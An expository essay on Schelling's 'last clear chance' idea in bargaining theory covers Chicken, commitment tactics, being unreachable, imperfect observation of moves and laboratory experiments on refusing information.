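# The last clear chance: how being unable to stop, or unable to be reached, shifts the burden of avoiding a collision

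## Two cars, and which driver can still stop

The last clear chance is a doctrine of accident law that the American economist Thomas Schelling applied to the theory of bargaining and conflict. It concerns two parties heading for a collision, which here means any outcome both want to avoid, such as a crash, a war, a dead hostage or a failed sale. While both can still give way, each has a reason to wait for the other to do it. Once one of them visibly cannot, the other has the last chance to prevent the collision, and the burden of doing so. Schelling saw that people and governments sometimes create this situation on purpose by giving up their own ability to stop.

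The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, described it as a sport of "youthful degenerates", played on a long straight road with a white line down the middle, and likened it to nuclear brinkmanship. The best-known method for winning comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. In *On Escalation* (1965), he imagined a driver who gets into the car visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is going fast. Kahn added that this driver is in trouble if his opponent is not watching or tries the same thing.

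The scene is a joke, but it runs together three handicaps that work in quite different ways.

A drunk driver can still see the other car and turn, but his judgement is unreliable, so his opponent can no longer count on him to do the sensible thing. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality", in a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints among his sayings. He meant that irrational conduct, or merely the expectation of it, can bring a rational advantage. A sober driver can therefore use the same tactic by acting drunk. In *Bargaining Tactics*, a set of university course notes, Miller (2005) accordingly lists the drunken driver among the messages that project an image. He warns that this image endangers the person who projects it, because it gives the opponent a motive to strike first.

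The driver in dark glasses can still steer and may have excellent judgement, but nothing his opponent does can influence him because he cannot see it. Such a driver is unreachable, meaning he cannot receive what the other party says or does before his own action is final. A responsive driver can see what the other has done and still change course. Schelling discussed a political case in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). British and American diplomats in the early 1950s tried to warn Iran's leader, Mossadegh, of the damage his country would suffer in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and could not tell whether he understood them. Against someone who cannot hear, Schelling wrote, the threat cannot work "and you very likely will not even make it". But a driver who cannot see may still swerve for reasons of his own, so his opponent cannot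 predict what he will do from his blindness alone.

A driver who throws out the steering wheel does show his opponent that he can no longer swerve. This is a commitment, a step that removes one's own option of giving way or makes it too damaging to use. *Rationality Analysis in Antitrust*, which uses the game to discuss competition law, has the driver disconnect the brakes as well, since a car that cannot turn might still stop. The magazine New Statesman groups feigned drunkenness with the discarded wheel as ways of appearing irrational, but once the wheel is on the road, the opponent need not judge the driver's state of mind. Brewminate (2025), a history website, comes closer to this distinction by treating Kahn's wheel as a separate variant from the cultivated image of madness.

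### The game in numbers

Chicken is defined only by how each driver ranks the four outcomes. Each driver most prefers to go straight while the other gives way, then for both to give way, then to give way alone, and least prefers the collision. The payoffs below are one set that fits this ranking, with the number before the comma belonging to the driver named on the left.

| | Other driver gives way | Other driver goes straight |
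|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Driver goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver gives way, a driver gets 4 by going straight and 3 by giving way. If the other goes straight, he gets 1 by giving way and 0 by going straight. Each driver therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only his own. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one driver gives way. Both drivers giving way produces the highest total, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain by going straight instead.

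In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *p*. Giving way then earns an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and going straight earns 4(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. If each driver goes straight half the time, neither can do better by changing. A quarter of meetings then end in collision, and each driver averages 2, less than the 3 each would get if both gave way. If the same two drivers keep meeting, the chance that they have never collided falls to about 6 percent after ten meetings. Kahn had a similar worry about governments. A July 1965 review of his book in The New York Review of Books quoted his warning about chicken "being played once too often".

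By the same calculation, a driver with these payoffs should give way as soon as he thinks the other is more likely than not to go straight. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) sets out a version of this idea that Daniel Ellsberg developed in 1959. He called it critical risk, the highest risk of conflict that a player will accept before backing down. It depends heavily on how bad the collision is. If the collision's payoff drops from 0 to −98 and the other payoffs stay the same, the critical risk falls from one half to one in a hundred. This is why acting drunk can work. When the crash would be terrible enough, a modest suspicion that the driver will go straight is enough to make the opponent give way.

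The payoffs don't determine which of the two drivers yields. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes the same point with a game about property. Two people each choose whether to claim a thing or defer. A lone claimant gets 9 and anyone who defers gets nothing, but if both claim, each loses 1. In the random equilibrium, each claims nine times in ten, so they clash in 81 percent of meetings and on average gain nothing. A custom that recognises one of them as the owner would save the full 9. Custom is one way of choosing between equilibria, and it works because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

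Commitment can also settle who gives way, and it needs no custom. If a driver throws out his steering wheel in full view, his opponent knows he can no longer swerve. The opponent would get 0 from a collision and 1 from giving way, so he gives way. The driver without a wheel gets 4, twice his average in the random equilibrium, while his opponent gets 1, half his average. When the tactic works, it avoids the risk of collision in the random equilibrium but divides the payoffs much less evenly.

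Removing the steering wheel is the extreme case because it makes giving way impossible. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, distinguishes reducing one's freedom of action from changing one's future payoffs, and Miller gives an example of the second, a driver who brings all his friends to watch. If the shame of swerving in front of them lowers the value of giving way by 2, then giving way is worth 1 when the other driver also gives way and −1 when he does not. Going straight is worth 4 and 0 in the same two cases, so it is now better in both. The driver can still swerve but no longer has a reason to, and an opponent who has seen the friends and knows how much they matter to him can work that out.

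### Who is left holding the last chance

Schelling applied the legal phrase to bargaining in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He noted that an accident becomes inevitable at some moment before it happens, and that the two parties may not lose their ability to prevent it at the same time. A bargainer who makes a commitment exploits that difference in timing. He gives up any further initiative after arranging matters so that the other party will do best by choosing in the bargainer's favour, and he makes sure the other party understands this. Schelling's example is less dramatic than Kahn's. His driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver, realising this, has to yield.

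*Arms and Influence* divides the time before a collision into a period when either party could avert it, very likely a period when only one could, and a period when neither can. If two cars are eight seconds from impact, and one needs four seconds to get out of the way and the other needs two, either driver can prevent the crash during the first four seconds. For the next two seconds only the driver of the quicker car can, and in the final two nobody can. The law, with qualifications, puts the responsibility on the party who had the last clear chance. Schelling's tactic works without a court, because if the driver of the slower car throws out his steering wheel at the start, both drivers know that his opponent has the last clear chance for six seconds instead of two.

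It doesn't need any machinery either. Schelling explained in the same way how Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying down on the tracks, and how civil rights protesters stopped bulldozers on building sites. A bulldozer can stop more quickly than a man lying in front of it can get up and move. At some point, therefore, only the operator can prevent bloodshed. From then on, the protester's threat to stay is completely credible, because he couldn't get out of the way even if he changed his mind.

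In this sense, weakness can be strength in bargaining. If an army can retreat across a bridge behind it, an enemy who thinks it would rather do so than fight has every reason to keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide what to do about an army that can only resist. Schelling found the principle in the Greek general Xenophon, who, facing an attack he had not sought, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter the enemy. When Xenophon himself had to charge a hill, he left its defenders a way out because he wanted them to leave.

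Government agencies can do this as well as armies. Schelling took from the economist Arthur Smithies the example of an agency that deliberately spends its annual budget early in the year, a tactic Smithies called "coercive deficiency". The legislature can insist that an agency economise while it still has money, but once the money is gone, legislators must either vote more funds or let the service stop. If they would rather pay than lose the service, the agency gets its money because it can no longer keep the service running by economising. Schelling mentions a remedy, which is to release the budget in instalments, making it hard for the agency to be without money for long.

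Schelling argued "that certain options are an embarrassment", meaning those an opponent expects to look too attractive in an emergency. Swerving is such an option for Kahn's driver. This argument runs against the ordinary belief that more options are better. The American Defense Department had made something of a principle of that belief by the 1960s, and wanted many possible responses to any enemy move. Schelling still thought the principle was a good one.

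### What the tactic needs

The manoeuvre succeeds only if the loss of control is real and the other party knows of it in time, can still act, and prefers yielding to colliding. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A driver who throws out a spare wheel and keeps the real one can still win if his opponent believes he has lost control. But opponents know that spare wheels exist. Suppose the opponent thinks a bluffer would swerve at the last moment. With the payoffs in the table, yielding gives the opponent 1 for certain, while driving on gives him 4 against a bluffer and 0 against a driver who truly cannot turn. He should therefore yield only if he thinks the chance that the wheel is really gone is above three in four. Governments find it hard to inspire that much confidence. Schelling doubted that the United States could persuade the Soviet Union that it would carry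 out a ruinous threat without reconsidering and finding a reason to grant, in his children's phrase, "one more chance". He therefore advised arranging matters so that one cannot fail to react, rather than relying on declarations.

A commitment is observed when the other party knows about it while it can still act on the knowledge. Miller's example of an unobserved commitment is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy the world automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The Soviets install it without announcing it at once, and an unobserved commitment deters nobody. If Kahn's driver loses his steering wheel without his opponent noticing, and the opponent goes on choosing at random, half of their meetings end in collision instead of a quarter. The driver's average stays at 2 because his extra wins make up for his extra crashes, but the opponent's average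 drops from 2 to one half. If the opponent was confidently expecting him to swerve, they crash for certain.

Knowing about the commitment doesn't help an opponent who can no longer turn. He may have learned of it too late, in the last two of the eight seconds, or he may have thrown out his own steering wheel. The second possibility is the more serious objection to the tactic because the payoffs are the same on both sides, so, as Zagare and Kilgour point out, each party has the same incentive to make concession impossible for itself. According to Miller's notes, the first player to commit wins, which is true when one player clearly commits first. If both commit before either sees the other do so, each has tried to leave the other with the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and neither has it. Schelling recognised this danger in his 1956 essay and thought that fear of it would discourage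 people from committing.

The requirement that the other party prefer yielding to colliding is the easiest to overlook, because Chicken has it built in. If pride or the prospect of later demands lowers the opponent's payoff for giving way alone from 1 to below 0, he will drive on even though he sees the other driver has thrown away his steering wheel and understands what that means. Zagare and Kilgour object on this ground to all the Cold War theory that took Chicken as its model of a nuclear crisis. They argue that the assumption that conflict is the worst outcome for both sides is critical to that theory and not clearly justified. They also repeat the admission of Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had worked with the game, that there was "little evidence for the validity of the propositions" about how to bargain in a crisis. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the two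 cars, but it does mean that a driver about to throw away his wheel is relying on the other driver preferring to yield, and won't be able to correct the mistake if he is wrong.

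## Bargaining by letter: what being unreachable does on its own

Kahn's driver wears dark glasses and also throws out his steering wheel, so the story can't show what the glasses would achieve alone. Schelling had separated the two nine years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*, in an example about the sale of a house. He imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever hears an offer that includes them knows it is final.

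A buyer in this society would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If he says "$16,000, cross my heart", he can't go any higher, and the seller must accept that price or keep the house. The buyer gets his price unless the seller has already sworn to accept no less than $19,000. Each knows how far the other could go, so the outcome depends only on who swears first. The other party then has the last clear chance to save the sale.

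Schelling doesn't give the seller's lowest price. If it is $15,000, bargaining over the house has almost the same payoffs as the case of the two cars. Swearing an oath corresponds to going straight, and not swearing one to giving way. A sale at $16,000 gives the buyer a gain of $4,000 and the seller $1,000, and a sale at $19,000 reverses those gains. If neither swears an oath and they split the difference at $17,500, each gains $2,500. Without a sale, neither gains anything.

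Schelling then has the buyer and seller bargain by letter. An oath binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives, and by then he may have signed his own. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, the sale is off, even though both would have preferred either price to no sale.

The slower the post, the more easily this happens. Suppose a letter takes three days and the buyer signs an oath on the tenth of the month. Any oath the seller signed after the seventh hasn't reached the buyer yet, and the seller may still sign one at any time before the buyer's letter arrives on the thirteenth. A bargainer who writes therefore has to sign three days before the other, rather than just first as he would face to face, and he can't know whether he has.

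Each party must therefore weigh the chance that the other has signed or is about to. If each signs with probability 0.6, neither can do better by acting differently. In 36 percent of cases both sign and the house stays unsold. On average each gains $1,600, which is $900 less than he would get if neither signed and they split the difference.

### The buyer with no address

Now suppose the buyer is travelling from town to town. He can post letters but has no address for replies, and the seller knows this. Schelling thought that such an asymmetry "may well favor" the party who can't receive messages, because the other's commitment can't deter him from making his own. If the seller swears an oath and the buyer has sworn too, the sale is lost. A seller who hasn't sworn can still accept the offer in the buyer's letters.

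A foreign buyer may have the same advantage even when he is in the room. Suppose that oaths require a special ceremony, and the buyer wouldn't recognise the seller's ceremony if he saw it. A seller who realises this knows that a stalemate will follow unless he refrains from taking an oath.

Being unreachable helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. A buyer without an address is at risk from every oath the seller has ever signed, not just those from the last three days. If the seller thinks the post is working normally, he will sign, wait for the buyer to give in, and receive a letter that makes the sale impossible. In that case, the buyer's isolation makes a stalemate more likely without benefiting him.

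Schelling added a qualification in brackets. If the party who cannot communicate can pretend not to know this, the other may hold back for fear that the first has committed himself unwittingly. The reasoning seems to be that a man who knows his mail isn't getting through has cause to be careful, because the other's silence proves nothing and, if his own letters aren't leaving town either, an oath can't help him. An opponent who can count on that caution may commit himself. But a man who seems to believe the post is working may take silence to mean that nobody has sworn anything, and swear an oath himself. It is then safer for the opponent not to commit himself, so being cut off can help a man who seems not to have noticed.

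Real commitments are weaker than these oaths, but unreachability can also keep them from being cancelled. Schelling's buyer might bet a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying more would then cost him an extra $5,000. But the seller can find the third person and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. If the third person agrees, the bargaining starts again. The bet holds only if the third person is hard to find or expensive to bring into the negotiation.

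The same is true of a purchasing agent whose directors have forbidden him to go above $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. He may be sitting across the table and hearing every word, but his position is firm because nobody can reach the directors to change his instructions. Schelling mentions a messenger carrying an offer who is too far from his sender to get new instructions before time runs out.

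### Deaf, committed, or both

The game of Chicken shows more exactly how much of the buyer's advantage comes from being unreachable and how much comes from his oath. Drivers A and B have the same payoffs as before: each gets 4 for going straight alone, 3 if both give way, 1 for giving way alone and 0 in a collision.

If A visibly goes first and B is responsive, A goes straight and B settles for a payoff of 1. B would do better if A had no way to show him the move.

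Suppose instead that B is unreachable and A knows it. A may still move first, but his choice can't influence B's, so the game is the same as if they chose at the same moment. All three equilibria of that game are possible again. B is no longer certain to get 1, but he isn't guaranteed more either. One equilibrium gives him 4 and another still gives him 1. In the random one he averages more than 1, but the two drivers together average 4, instead of the 5 they shared when A went first.

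To be sure of 4, B must also be committed to going straight, and A must know it while he can still turn. B's commitment gives A his reason to turn. Being unreachable helps B less, by preventing A from forestalling him by committing first. If B could still respond and saw A's steering wheel on the road, he would have no reason to throw out his own.

| Situation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight in view of a responsive B | 4 | 1 |
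| A knows that B is unreachable, and neither is committed | 4, 1 or an average of 2 | 1, 4 or an average of 2 |
| B is unreachable and committed, and A knows it in time | 1 | 4 |
| Both are unreachable and committed | 0 | 0 |

The last row is again the case where the letters cross. B's method works only if A can receive the news, so it fails completely against an opponent who uses the same method.

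It also fails if A never learns that B can't see. A will go straight, expecting B to notice and give way. The most B can then get is 1, by giving way without having seen anything, and if he goes straight half the time, he averages one half. So when A doesn't know that B is blind, B can't do better than a driver who can see, and he may do much worse.

Schelling made a similar point about threats in the same book. Someone who doesn't know that his threat can't be received may make it, fail, and then have to carry it out, which hurts both parties. This is why he wanted soldiers facing a riot to show the crowd that its messages weren't getting through. They should be strangers to the town, keep moving, avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers. He cited the state troops who put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 when the local police could not. The case is suggestive at most, because troops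 from elsewhere also go home afterwards. Schelling recognised that this gives the crowd fewer chances to take revenge on them, whether or not they react to the jeers.

### How much doubt is enough

Outside the examples, A rarely knows whether B can see him. Suppose A thinks that B is responsive with probability *r* and will otherwise go straight. The arithmetic is the same as for the spare wheel, with a responsive B in place of the bluffer. A gets 4*r* on average if he goes straight and 1 if he gives way, so he should give way only if *r* is below one quarter.

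The figure is only an illustration and, like Ellsberg's critical risk, depends on how bad the collision is. It depends just as much on the assumption that B is "otherwise certain to go straight", which makes him committed as well as blind. If A expects an unreachable B to go straight only three times in four, he should give way only if *r* is below one in seven. If A expects an unreachable B to go straight half the time, giving way is never the better choice. Going straight is better for A if there is any chance that B can see, and equally good if there is none, so B's blindness gives him no leverage.

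Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, proved that gaining information can't leave a player worse off in equilibrium if the other players' information stays the same. People often conclude from games like these that knowledge is dangerous to have, but Neyman pointed out that the usual argument compares two different games. B can see in one and not in the other, and A knows which one he is in, so A's information changes along with B's. To isolate the effect of B's sight, one has to put both possibilities into a single larger game and leave A's information unchanged.

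The drivers illustrate his result. Suppose A believes there is a one in seven chance that B can see. In one equilibrium, A goes straight half the time. If B can't see, he goes straight three-quarters of the time and averages 2 points. If B can see, he goes straight whenever A gives way and gives way whenever A goes straight. He then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, so being able to see gains him half a point. But if A became certain that B could see, A would go straight every time and B would be back to 1.

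In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) carried out the same exercise for two firms that choose how much to produce. When neither sees the other's choice, each earns 6. When the follower can see the leader's output and the leader knows it, the leader produces more and earns 7, while the follower cuts back and earns 2. In another version, the leader knows only the probability that the follower can see its output. If that probability is two thirds or less, the leader acts as if the follower couldn't see. At three quarters or more it commits to the larger output, and in between it randomises. A follower that can see never earns less than one that can't, and it earns more when the leader randomises, 10/3 against 8/3.

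B would therefore do best with glasses that look black from the outside but are clear from the inside. If A believes B can't see and gives way, B gets 4, and if A drives on anyway, B can still swerve and get 1. Schelling's soldiers in effect have such glasses, since they can see the crowd. But A may know that such glasses are available. The more common they become, the higher A should put *r*, and once *r* exceeds one quarter, black glasses stop working even for people who really are blind.

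### A dirty windscreen

So far B has seen A either perfectly or not at all. The economist Kyle Bagwell studied the case in between in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) and found that even slight noise in the observation of the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Bagwell's example resembles the two firms, not Chicken. A leader and a follower each choose between an aggressive course S and an ordinary course C. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives these payoffs, with the leader's first.

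| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match whatever the leader does. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more point by playing C than S, so if neither can see the other's choice, both play C and get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does better to play S, because the follower will match it and the leader will get 5.

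Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 times in 100, and he is sure that the leader has played S. If the report is C, he will assume it is an error and play S anyway. But a leader who knows that the follower will play S whatever the report can switch to C and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be sure. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to play C, as if there had been no report.

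A perfectly reliable report has the same effect if the follower must spend a little money or time to read it. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed this for several standard models of competition between firms. The follower might have to pay a spy or, if it is a computer program, spend time simulating another program.

Morgan and Várdy (2005) explain the reasoning in their earlier paper on lobbying and similar contests, *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. They argue that the follower learns nothing by looking, because in equilibrium he has already correctly worked out how much effort the leader will make. He therefore won't pay even a penny to look. The leader knows that nobody is watching and chooses as he would have in private. He could give the follower a reason to look by being unpredictable, but in these contests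 he always has a single best level of effort, so he chooses it.

The follower may lose by this too. *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory course blog, gives an example in which both players get 3 if the leader behaves well and the follower trusts him, and 2 if the leader cheats and the follower protects himself. If the leader cheats a trusting follower, the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 1. If the leader behaves well but the follower doesn't trust him, both get 0. Both would like the leader to commit himself to good behaviour. But a follower who expects good behaviour won't pay to confirm it, and the leader, knowing this, cheats. The post suggests that the follower should commit himself first, by paying the cost of looking in advance. It also suggests that a follower who would suffer from the leader's commitment should do the opposite and be unreachable when the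 news arrives, for example on a boat in Tahoe.

### Why Chicken is different

These results don't apply directly to the two cars. In Bagwell's example, the leader is tempted to abandon S as soon as he thinks the follower isn't paying attention. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to give way wants to go straight even if no one is watching.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state Bagwell's result as an equivalence. If the follower always has a single best reply, the noisy game has the same equilibria without randomising as the game where both players choose at the same time. In Bagwell's example, the only such equilibrium is C and C. Chicken has two, and in one of them A goes straight while B gives way, so noise doesn't rule out the outcome A wants.

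A slightly dirty windscreen takes away A's guarantee that B will give way. With a clean windscreen, B can't plausibly intend to go straight whatever happens, because once he sees A driving on he will prefer the payoff of 1 from giving way to the 0 from a collision. With a slightly dirty one he can, because if he is sure that A will give way, he will take any glimpse of A driving on for a smear on the glass and keep going. If A expects B to do this, A will give way, as B expected. Like complete blindness, a little dirt that both drivers know about makes it possible, but not certain, that A will be the one to yield. The same is true if looking takes a little effort, since a driver who is sure what the other will do sees no reason to look.

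The dirt makes a difference only if B is extremely sure of his prediction of what A will do, and surer of it than of what he sees. Suppose what he sees is right 99 times in 100, and that before looking he gives A more than one chance in 100 of going straight. If he then sees A driving straight on, he should think it more likely than not that A really is, and get out of the way.

The replies to Bagwell challenge this certainty in several ways. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In his example, if the noise is small, one of these equilibria is always close to the outcome the leader wants. When reports are 99 percent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium plays S 99 percent of the time and C the rest. A report of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the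 follower can no longer dismiss it, and he answers it with S about half the time. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy found that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment survives as long as reports are at least 75 percent accurate.

The result also holds with more than two players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, a game with slightly noisy observation always has an equilibrium close to at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation. A similar equilibrium can exist when looking lowers the follower's payoff, if the players have only a few options. In the blog's example, if looking lowers it by 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the leader behaves well 95 percent of the time and the follower checks on him half the time. The leader then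 gets 3 and the follower 2.9, so the post's conclusion that both must end up with 2 is too pessimistic.

That solution fails in the lobbying contests, where the leader can choose any level of effort and won't randomise. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that it works again if the follower can choose how precisely to observe the leader's effort, rather than having to observe it perfectly or not at all. An equilibrium then exists in which the leader randomises and keeps the whole value of his commitment.

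Other replies drop the assumption that the follower can work out the leader's move without observing it. Morgan and Várdy themselves found that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones but not every time. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that in practice a follower will always have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, and so will want to observe the move. Their reply is the most persuasive because it requires only that people are unsure of one another, not a particular equilibrium. Huck and Müller found that leaders in laboratory experiments mostly kept their advantage despite the noise.

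For the two cars, then, slightly imperfect observation protects B much less than Bagwell's theorem might suggest. If A is the sort of driver who might have thrown out his steering wheel, B has every reason to clear his windscreen and look. To be safe from A's commitments, B must be completely unable to receive them, and A must know this.

### Hanging up

In some disputes, a party can win just by going out of reach at the right moment, without making any commitment. In a later chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a husband and wife arguing by telephone over where to meet for dinner. The wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up.

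She could still walk to her husband's favourite restaurant, and nobody would fine her for it, so she hasn't given up her choice as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. But suppose that dinner together is worth 3 to her and 2 to him at the place she named, and 2 to her and 3 to him at the place he prefers, while dinner apart is worth nothing to either. He can no longer tell her that he is going somewhere else. If he goes to the place he prefers, he will probably eat alone, so he goes to hers.

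He also has good reason to believe her. If she secretly meant to go to his restaurant, she would gain nothing by sending him to the other one, since above all she wants to be where he is. A driver's last message before a collision is harder to believe. A driver who means to swerve still wants his opponent to think he is going straight, because he gets 3 instead of 1 if the opponent is frightened into swerving too. The opponent knows this and discounts what he hears. That is why B has to show A a steering wheel on the road instead of just saying he won't swerve.

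The dead line is still necessary. If the husband could answer, he would name his own restaurant and they would be arguing again. By hanging up, she makes her proposal the last one they both know, and he can't replace it. If they both named a restaurant at the same instant and hung up without hearing each other, they would be in the same position as the two letter writers, except that either could still try the other's restaurant afterwards. And if he would rather eat alone than let her win this way, she will eat alone too.

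Sometimes even the last message is unnecessary. Schelling observed that people often preserve the status quo by avoiding discussion of the alternatives, even by turning off a hearing aid if necessary. A couple who always eat at the same restaurant will go there again unless one can get the other to listen to a different idea.

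## Laboratory games: players who may refuse to see a demand

Schelling invented the travelling buyer and the wife who hangs up. Real people might not see the point of making themselves unreachable, because in everyday life knowing more nearly always helps. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether 254 students at the University of Copenhagen would refuse information. Most of them learned to do so when refusing was to their advantage, but it took them some time. An earlier working paper, Poulsen and Roos's *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), gives the details.

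Players A and B have 100 points to divide. A demands a number of points, and then B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A hundred points were worth 20 Danish kroner, about $3.60. Each student kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round.

If B sees A's demand, he has the last clear chance to save the bargain. If A asks for 90, B can take the remaining 10 or leave them both with nothing. A player who cares only about money takes the 10, and an A who expects this asks for 99 or 100. But if A knows that B can't see the demand, the two are in effect choosing at the same moment, and any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium. Poulsen and Roos assumed that players would settle on 50 each, because it is the only equal split. B should therefore refuse to look, since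 he would get 50 points instead of at most 1.

The students played four versions of the game. In the first, B decided at the start whether he would see A's demand, and A learned of this decision before making the demand. In the second, B again decided at the start, but A didn't learn his decision. In the third, A made his demand and B then decided whether to look at it. The fourth was a benchmark in which B always saw the demand.

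The first version is the only one in which theory predicts that B will refuse to look. In the second and third, A doesn't know whether B has refused, so refusing can't influence A and only stops B from fitting his own demand to A's. B should therefore look, and A should ask for nearly everything. These two versions differ only in whether B decides before or after A moves. Some earlier experiments had found that the order of moves affects people even when they can't observe one another, and Poulsen and Roos wanted to check for this effect.

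When A knew of B's decision, fewer than 40 percent of B players refused to look at the demand at first, but more than 85 percent refused towards the end. The average refusal rate over all rounds was 70.7 percent, compared with 18.2 percent when B decided first and A didn't know, and 11.2 percent when B decided after A had moved. The small gap between the last two averages came mostly from the early rounds and later disappeared. The table shows the average demands and earnings in points.

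| | A demanded | B demanded | A earned | B earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always saw the demand | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| B refused to look, and A knew | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B chose to look, and A knew | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B refused to look, and A didn't know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B chose to look, and A didn't know | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B refused to look after A had moved | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
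| B chose to look after A had moved | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

### Half the money, and who paid for it

When A knew that B had refused to look, the two nearly always split the points equally. In 382 such encounters, A asked for exactly 50 points 343 times and B did so 337 times. B earned 15 points more on average than when he looked.

B won only half the money because he was unreachable but not committed. He could have asked for 70 without looking, and that would have worked if A had expected it and asked for 30. But A had no reason to expect it.

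B's refusal to look made almost no difference to A, who averaged 46.1 points when B refused and 45.9 when B looked, even though A asked for much more when B looked. Many B players who could see a greedy demand preferred to get nothing rather than accept it. In the benchmark, when A asked for 65 points, 22 percent of B players asked for more than the 35 that were left, so the bargain failed. When A asked for 80, 70 percent asked for more than the 20 that were left. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) counts agreements in 76 percent of encounters where B had openly chosen to look and 93 percent where B had openly refused. B's extra points came mostly from bargains that would otherwise have failed.

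This comparison may overstate the benefit of refusing to B players, because they chose whether to look, and they looked most often in the early rounds, when everyone was still learning. Comparing all 15 rounds of the first version with the benchmark avoids this problem. B players who could openly refuse averaged about 42 points, including the rounds in which they looked, and their partners averaged 46, compared with 34.6 and 48.9 in the benchmark. By this measure, the option to refuse raised B's average by about seven points and lowered A's by about three.

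Refusing in secret, like driving blind towards someone who thinks you can see him, hurt both players. A still asked for about 60 points and B asked for about 49, as if A knew about the refusal, so more than half the points went to nobody. Compared with B players in the same version who looked at the demand, those who refused earned 12 fewer points on average, and their partners earned 23 fewer. These figures come from only about 60 encounters, since few B players refused in secret, but the losses were almost as large in the version where B decided after A had moved.

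A could have protected himself by asking for less. Poulsen worked out which demand would have earned A the most, given how B players actually behaved. It was 60 in the benchmark but only 50 where B decided after A had moved, because about one B player in nine hadn't looked and these players tended to ask for 50. The A players still asked for 59.5 on average. They found out after every round whether B had looked, but they hardly acted on it.

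### What the students had to unlearn

B players who did better by looking mostly looked from the first round. Refusing took longer to learn, which Poulsen attributes to an "information is good" bias that the students brought from ordinary life. They overcame this bias partly through experience. The more a B player had earned by refusing in earlier rounds, the more likely he was to refuse again.

B players might also have hesitated for fear that A would resent it, but A players showed little sign of resentment. When they learned that B wouldn't look, they asked for more than 50 only five times out of 382. Refusing to look is unusually inoffensive when it leads to an equal split. A buyer who made himself unreachable to pay less than the halfway price would probably meet more resistance.

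Someone selling his only house, or a government in its first crisis, doesn't get 15 rounds to learn, and so is closer to the position of the students in round one, when most B players still chose to look. Learning can also be slower than in Copenhagen. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms could each set their output early or late. Setting it early was better whatever the other firm did, but many players waited, and their number fell only very slowly. This may be because they also had to learn how the two outputs determined their profits.

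Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, studied a different kind of ignorance. They showed each pair of participants two games, one of which the pair would play. Each participant chose whether to find out, for free, which game it was, and his partner learned of this choice before they played. In some combinations of games, the players' interests conflicted in both games. In others they coincided in both, and in a third set they conflicted in one game and coincided in the other.

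An invented example shows why someone might prefer not to know. A chooses whether to trust B or stay out, and if A stays out, both get nothing. If A trusts B, B can cooperate or grab. If B cooperates, he gets 3 and A gets 2. If he grabs, A loses 4 and B gets either 4 or 1, depending on which of two equally likely games they are playing. A doesn't know which game it is. If B knows, he will grab when it gets him 4, so A would lose 1 on average by trusting him and stays out. If B doesn't know, grabbing would get him only 2.5 on average, so he will cooperate. A can then trust him, and B gets 3 instead of nothing.

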